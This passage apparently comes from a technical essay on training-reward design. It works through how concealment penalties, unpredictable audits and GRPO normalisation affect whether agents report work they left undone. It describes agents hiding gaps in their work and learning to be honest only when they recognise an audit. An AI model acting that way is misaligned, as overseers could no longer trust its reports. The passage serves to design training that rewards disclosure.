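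Like any large penalty for concealment, this one would also punish honest mistakes, so an agent that overlooked a module would lose the full five points. Some pressure is useful because it encourages agents to check their work before they report it. But a careful agent would also lose five points if the audit were mistaken, so a second grader should confirm the finding before the larger deduction applies. Agents must also be unable to predict which attempts are audited, because an agent that can recognize an audit could learn to be honest only when audited.

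The training method can cancel the effect of a large deduction. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, four disclose the gap and four hide it, and that the designer audits whole groups at a time. Assume also that the ordinary grader misses every hidden gap and the audit finds them all. Under the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, hiding gets an advantage of +1 and disclosing gets −1 in every unaudited group. In an audited group the signs reverse, but the sizes stay the same whether the deduction for concealment is 2 or 10. The designer would have to audit more than half of the groups for training to favor disclosure on average. Without the division, a deduction of 5 keeps its full size, and auditing just over 20% of the groups is enough.

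Nobody seems to have published a training experiment that varied the share of audited attempts, so these percentages are only predictions. A designer could start with a share well above the calculated minimum and then lower it, using a separate set of fully audited tasks to check whether agents still report what they left undone.
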